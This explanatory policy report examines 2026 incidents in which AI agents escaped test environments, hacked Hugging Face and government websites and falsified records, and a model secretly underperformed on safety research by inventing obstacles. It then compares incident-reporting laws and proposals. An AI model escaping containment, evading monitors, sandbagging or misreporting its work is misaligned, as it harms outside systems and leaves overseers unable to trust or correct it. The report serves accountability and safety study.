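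OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitors after the attack, knowing how it had happened, so they may do less well against a different kind of attack.

Anthropic used OpenAI's published details in its own research. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that let it earn a high score by cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face intrusion. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems. None of the other models run in the same simulations, including several that Anthropic sells, misbehaved as badly. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating during training can lead to intrusions later, though Anthropic does not think it was the only cause.

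The company also acknowledged that it had found flaws in more than 10 percent of its training tasks during an overhaul that spring, and that staff had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms.

### The September revelations and the pause

An early test of OpenAI's changes came on September 20, when a research model gained limited internet access. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI detected the problem far faster than in July, when it took 11 days to notice that agents were on the internet, but it was slow to stop the model. A month earlier, it had set a goal of pausing an activity if staff could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

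OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to "Managing frontier AI risk", which OpenAI published in November 2026. OpenAI also wrote there that it could now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The public learned of the pause several days after it began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI had also just disclosed several incidents from the summer involving federal websites. In one, agents found keys for retrieving Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI warned the agencies, which said they had found no sign of harm. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems,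 said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

The next day, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an evaluator would consider a problem. Many were not yet public. They included attempts to escape from test environments, get around monitors and hijack websites. By then, OpenAI's known incidents also included a breach of an Australian government website and the posting of 53 ChatGPT users' images online.

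The total sounds worse than it probably is. It includes failed attempts, and some of the episodes came from tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave. Most caused no known harm. Companies also run a huge number of tests. If a company ran 500,000 tests and its monitors flagged 2 percent, it would have 10,000 episodes to review. One of Anthropic's models tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs of a particular test, but the researchers had made the task impossible to solve any other way.

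As in aviation and hospitals, a raw count is a poor measure of safety. It would be more useful to know how many episodes affected real systems, how serious they were, and how long each company took to tell those affected. Neither company seems to have published such a breakdown. Altman admitted that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", but said the Hugging Face intrusion was still the most severe incident it had found.

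### Whom the politicians blamed

The intrusions quickly became a political issue, but opinion did not divide neatly along party lines. In August, Reuters reported that Steve Bannon, a longtime ally of President Trump, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, both blamed the president's ties to the technology industry for his limited response. Bannon wanted at least a basic system of regulation. Wyden complained that Republicans were trying to block state AI laws.

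Technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. In 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the committee $25 million. In May, after lobbying, Trump postponed an order on testing advanced AI, and in June his administration announced voluntary tests instead. The lobbying is more direct evidence of the industry's influence than the donations, which do not prove that it shaped the response to the intrusions.

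Fifty-one House Democrats sent letters to the two companies on August 10, with 29 signing the letter to OpenAI and 22 the letter to Anthropic. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they asked how the agents had escaped, how OpenAI had monitored them, and what Anthropic had changed since. These were much the same questions an engineer would have asked. OpenAI's post-mortem answered some of them 16 days later, but OpenAI had promised that report before the letters arrived, so Congress deserves little credit for it.

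A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on September 30. The Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the senators a detailed outside account of what the agents had done. But METR had not examined how OpenAI's managers responded to the early warnings, and Altman could have answered questions about that. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents.

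Hawley suggested that AI companies should pay for any damage their systems cause. That would give them a stronger reason to prevent intrusions, but it could also discourage disclosure. Anthropic told two organizations about intrusions they had not noticed, which would have cost it more if it had expected to pay damages. Under Kaplow and Shavell's approach, a company would pay less if it came forward by itself.

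The senators also disagreed about China, but not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that the United States would fall behind if it slowed down and China did not. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Trump had already said that he would not be "putting on brakes", though he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. This argument matters for policy but doesn't help engineers decide how to contain an agent.

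The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion broke the state's law on computer access. The group asked the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the intrusion was serious. The case could show other companies how much a public admission can hurt them in court.

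European regulators may prove harder to satisfy. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). Some lawyers argued that a research exemption puts such tests outside EU law. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves. If the Commission treats them no better than companies that said nothing, others may conclude that keeping quiet is safer.

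### Hiding and not knowing

Outsiders can easily mistake a company's ignorance for secrecy, because they hear nothing in either case. OpenAI's leaders probably did not know before July 20 that their agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company trying to hide an intrusion would be unlikely to ask the victim whether the company's own data was safe. ITPro reported that Reuters' sources also said OpenAI had not known until after Hugging Face contained the attack.

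However, ignorance is convenient for OpenAI because, as Hutchins pointed out, hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly. A law professor at the Senate hearing likewise said that criminal laws usually depend on human intent. The outside checks also have limits. METR did not investigate how OpenAI handled the warnings, and OpenAI had brought in CrowdStrike, the security firm that helped validate the main findings, to assist its lawyers. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the people who knew about the message board did not tell the company's leaders.

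Anthropic's intrusions between April and July are a clearer case of a company not knowing what had happened. The evidence was in its records, but it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. Companies that check too little can miss their own incidents, and this may be a bigger obstacle to learning about safety than deliberate concealment. It is also easier to fix, as Anthropic found all three intrusions within about a day of starting its search.

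The companies clearly had some information that they chose not to publish. OpenAI withheld its instructions to the agents and most of their reasoning. Anthropic said in July that it would publish one edited transcript and hold back the others to protect the victims. The September episodes are harder to judge. Some were still under review. OpenAI disclosed the incidents on government websites weeks or months after they happened, and outsiders can't tell when its staff first understood them.

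More evidence suggests that political pressure did not silence the companies. OpenAI gave outsiders access to transcripts while members of Congress were demanding answers, and it announced its pause in the middle of the September scandal. Anthropic published a long report on the risks of its models in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) found some of the contents alarming and praised the company for revealing things it did not have to, but noted that the praise assumed Anthropic had not left out the worst.

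On November 4, after the hearing and the lawsuit, OpenAI published "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", which reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched programming tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the tasks presented as safety research and about 16 percent in the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

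The drop was associated with ethical doubts that the model expressed about the work. OpenAI said that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during training, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

No victim could have exposed this problem, and outsiders would have struggled to detect it, so OpenAI could probably have kept it quiet. The disclosure was also awkward, because OpenAI had just promised to rely more on monitoring. This suggests that months of criticism had not taught the company to say as little as possible. It does not show that political pressure made OpenAI more open, because nobody knows what it would have published in a calmer year. Any developer that uses AI for safety research can now give its own models matched tasks and look for the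 same gap.

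## Rules and channels for reporting AI incidents, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about the 2026 intrusions mostly by choice. Outsiders can also learn of AI incidents from databases of news stories, from reports that a few laws require, and perhaps soon from a confidential exchange that technology companies have proposed. All of these work better for incidents that hurt someone or caused a scandal than for near misses inside a company.

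### Databases built from news reports

In late 2018 Sean McGregor, a machine learning engineer, began the work that became the AI Incident Database. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) took aviation's shared accident records as a model and hoped that companies would search the database before releasing a product. For example, a company about to launch a translation feature could learn that a social network had once mistranslated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest.

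The OECD, an organization of mostly high-income countries, launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. The monitor uses software to sort the world's news into incidents and classify the harm, whereas people submit articles to McGregor's database and editors check them.

An aviation record often rests on an investigation, but a news story contains only what a reporter could find out and an editor thought worth printing. Suppose a company has 100 incidents, of which five hurt someone and 95 are near misses. If reporters hear of four of the harmful incidents and one near miss, a database built from the news would list five incidents, 80 percent of them harmful, when the true share is 5 percent. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but only after somebody has published a story about them.

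News coverage also distorts which harms look common. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the OECD's monitor for American incidents affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024 and found 600, concentrated in arts and entertainment. This concentration may reflect the heavy coverage of Hollywood's strikes over AI more than which workers face the most risk.

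### Who responds after an incident

News stories do show how people react. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 articles from the AI Incident Database. Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to tag articles in which the organization responsible acknowledges what happened. They had tagged 163 articles about 48 incidents, but only five of those articles were official statements from a developer or from whoever was using the system. The rest mostly quoted spokespeople answering reporters, or recorded the reactions of victims, parents and politicians.

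The official statements included Microsoft's about Tay, Google's about the pictures Gemini generated, and one about a security robot that had run into a 16-month-old boy. Richards and colleagues complain that none explained what the company had learned. That fairly describes most of what the database contains, but it is too harsh on Google, whose fuller blog post named two tuning errors.

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organization had built and used the system in about 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with tagged responses. Neither the developer nor the user was known in 9.4 percent of all incidents, but in 29 percent of those with responses. Most of these anonymous cases involved deepfakes. The tags include other people's reactions, so the figures are better evidence of which incidents caused an outcry than of which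 companies behaved well. The 29 percent is also only about 14 incidents.

One of the loudest outcries followed reports in 2023 that students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, had circulated fake nude pictures of their classmates. The police had not recovered any of the pictures. Parents organized meetings, a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington, and a Democrat and a Republican reintroduced a bill in Congress. Richards and colleagues think the lack of any legal remedy helped mobilize people. The database records much less response to wrongful arrests involving police AI tools, although the harm was substantial and it was clear which police force was responsible.

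Public anger can also change who gets the blame. Journalists have often blamed the driver when a Tesla on Autopilot crashed, but when one hit a parked police car in California, they asked why Tesla was allowed to sell an unfinished system. The victim's power may also affect how a company responds. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay offended users, but opened an investigation within a month when another of its AI products harmed an organization. Two cases are only weak evidence of such an effect.

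### What other industries do

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. All but one had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

They identify seven choices for anyone designing a reporting system:

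- whether its goal is learning or accountability
- who reports, and to whom
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards, from sharing the lesson to punishing someone

A reporting system's goal shapes most of its other design choices. A regulator that fines people for what they report will discourage voluntary reports, so few systems pursue both learning and accountability. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need separate systems, such as a confidential one for the industry and another that lets citizens prompt an audit.

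Several groups may also need to report AI incidents, because no single group sees everything. One study estimated that 91 percent of collisions between American commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one system, but air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added detail to another 7 percent. Similarly, Hugging Face could see what the intruders did on its servers in July 2026, while OpenAI had the records of what its agents were trying to do.

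*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that AI still has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. Companies also can't rely entirely on software to notice their incidents, since in one study of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of them.

There is also no agreement on how to count incidents. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 1,000 people, one regulator could record a single incident and another 1,000. A politician could then cite whichever total supported their view of how safe the technology is.

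### What California requires

The most important American reporting law is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

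- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

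The last kind does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the rule about deception could have applied. OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their records. A lawyer could argue that the exception for tests did not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The lawyer would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

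People may learn little even from a report that meets the threshold. The law requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not the cause. Officials may share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), but the public can't obtain it through a records request. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee in the state assembly, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

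Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the gap on Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047. Wiener told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the intrusion. He was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in being right, but SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

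### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), the act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. Faster reporting will not help with incidents outside that definition.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could find incidents that the developer overlooked or chose not to mention.

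The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines by the harm they cause, with deadlines ranging from 2 to 15 days. The EU's code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the law, adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another.

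### The exchange that technology companies proposed

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations including Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on August 4, 2026. SAFE's main purpose is to share lessons from AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for learning from these events without assigning blame.

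Members would have to report an AI system that entered someone else's computers without authorization, breached confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected the probing was unauthorized. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a rule that would have covered Anthropic's intrusions: believing that an environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it".

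The member would warn affected organizations as soon as possible and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data. It would send the exchange a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. It would also keep a record of the agent's instructions, actions and permissions, which an Nvidia executive compared to a flight recorder.

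OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Hugging Face, which helped write the draft, could have reported what it knew as a victim, but without OpenAI and Anthropic the exchange would have missed everything else about the intrusions that prompted it.

The draft also differs from the American aviation scheme, in which NASA receives the reports and has no stake in the result. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) points out that under SAFE, the reports would go to the alliance itself. The Linux Foundation promises that no single company will control the findings. Accascina, the pilot writing in CircleID, wants public institutions to have a formal role from the start, and proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing the lessons unless there is a narrow, temporary reason to withhold them. If the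 lessons stayed private, people who build on freely available models would keep making mistakes that alliance members already understood.

The alliance was still inviting comments in September. The table compares its draft with the laws. The figure for the maximum EU fine comes from "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026), and the figure for California's comes from O'Melveny, a law firm.

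| | California and New York | EU AI Act and code of practice | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Critical safety incidents | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights | Unauthorized access, breaches of confidential information, and continued probing of real targets |
| Deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 2, 10 or 15 days under the Act, and 5 under the code for serious cybersecurity breaches | 4 business days |
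| Recipient | State officials | National regulators, or the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models | The exchange |
| Confidentiality | California exempts reports from records requests | Officials must protect confidential information | Confidential report, with some findings published |
| Protection from liability | No general protection | No general protection | None |
| Maximum penalty for silence | $1 million per violation in California, $1 million for a first violation in New York | €15 million or 3 percent of global turnover, whichever is higher | No legal penalty |
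| Near misses | Only deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Mostly not covered | Certain near misses |

### The dispute over immunity

Companies have a practical reason to want legal protection. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a candid account of a failure is what a plaintiff's lawyer would like to find. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. According to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, the SAFE draft leaves everyone's legal rights intact, so a victim could seek the evidence a member had preserved.

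*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends *safe harbors*, rules that protect companies from legal liability for what they report. GovAI proposes starting with a pilot. The exchange's supporters seem less worried. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but nobody had yet had to file a damaging report.

The argument against immunity is that outsiders have little ability to detect AI incidents themselves. Justin Flores, commenting on Accascina's article in CircleID, argued that air traffic controllers can spot a stray aircraft even if the pilot doesn't report it, while the public knew nothing of the recent AI escapes until companies chose to disclose them. Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same bargain as pilots. Accascina called this a very good point but replied that SAFE would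 at least provide a common record.

Kaplow and Shavell's theory of confession makes this dilemma harder, because the reduction in penalty for confessing has to be largest where outsiders are least able to check whether the company deserves it.

OpenAI and Anthropic spoke about the 2026 intrusions without immunity, which weakens the claim that companies will not speak without it. But both withheld many details, and immunity might be more useful for obtaining those than for obtaining the first admission.

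A limited version could answer much of the objection. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself in court, as they do with the NTSB's accident reports, but leave them free to use logs and witnesses. They could also limit the waiver of fines to near misses, where no victim loses a right to compensation, and deny it to a company that reported late or had ignored the same fault before. Pilots' immunity has similar limits.

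IAPS also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and gradually get it back if they take part in good faith. A company that withheld a report could lose money without anyone having to excuse its failures, but someone would still have to discover the omission.

McGregor advises companies to let their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. That could make one company's products safer but teach other companies little. For example, an engineer who reads a requirement to check a test's internet connection does not learn what happened when nobody checked. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because officials have shared information about software flaws for decades with less political resistance. He thinks H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, could be a start. It would define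 the main terms and create a path to federal reporting.

### Employees and outside researchers

Protecting employees who raise concerns is a way to learn about failures without excusing the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for taking concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

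In the disclosure model, this protection raises the exposure probability, q. But it covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who notices an agent on the internet may not qualify. Even a safety specialist would struggle to show a catastrophic danger if the agent had done no damage. The law also does not protect disclosures to journalists. The EU's protection is broader because its general whistleblower rules apply to breaches of the AI Act.

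Researchers outside the companies have less protection. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many of these researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They propose that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith research, and that a coordination centre pass a standard report to every affected company. This would help most with flaws that outsiders can find by using a model, but it would not reveal what happened in a private test.

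### The antitrust suit

Companies that want to warn each other may also worry about competition law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", September 2026).

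The suit is about slowing development, not sharing the causes of incidents. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break the law, so a company should be able to tell a rival how an agent escaped. An agreement that neither will release a model until both have fixed the problem would be riskier. But acting on some lessons requires a delay, and a cautious lawyer may prefer that safety staff at rival companies not talk at all.

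According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already let them share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities, but it is unclear how they use it. Nobody seems to have shown that the lawsuit reduced this sharing.

Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance that clearly distinguished sharing facts from agreeing on release dates would probably be enough for most incident reports.

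### Following one near miss

Suppose an AI agent in a company's internal test gets onto the internet when it should not. A monitor alerts the staff, who stop the agent before it reaches anyone else's system. The company has learned that its barrier has a flaw, and other developers' barriers may have the same flaw.

| Channel | What the company would have to do | Who would probably learn of it |
|---|---|---|
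| News databases | Nothing | Nobody, unless the company or a journalist publishes the story |
| California and New York | Probably nothing | Perhaps a few Californian officials |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Undergo its annual audit | Perhaps the auditor |
| EU | Probably nothing | Nobody outside the company |
| SAFE, if adopted | Report it, if the company is a member and the rules cover this kind of near miss | The exchange, and later other members through its recommendations |
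| Developers' existing agreement | Unclear | Perhaps rival developers |

California's officials might hear of it because large developers must send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But a summary could leave out a single escape, and the law lets only officials who need to know see the summaries.

Small changes to the story would change which reports are required. If the agent had read one file on a stranger's server, a SAFE member would have to tell the server's owner as soon as possible, but California would still probably not require a report. If the agent had deceived the monitor, California might require a report, but only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

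GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the most serious. Lawmakers would need to set a threshold, because companies were already reviewing tens of thousands of suspicious episodes in September 2026. They could require a report only when an agent gets past a barrier that the developer was relying on to contain it. That would cover the escape in this example and leave out the many attempts that a barrier stopped.
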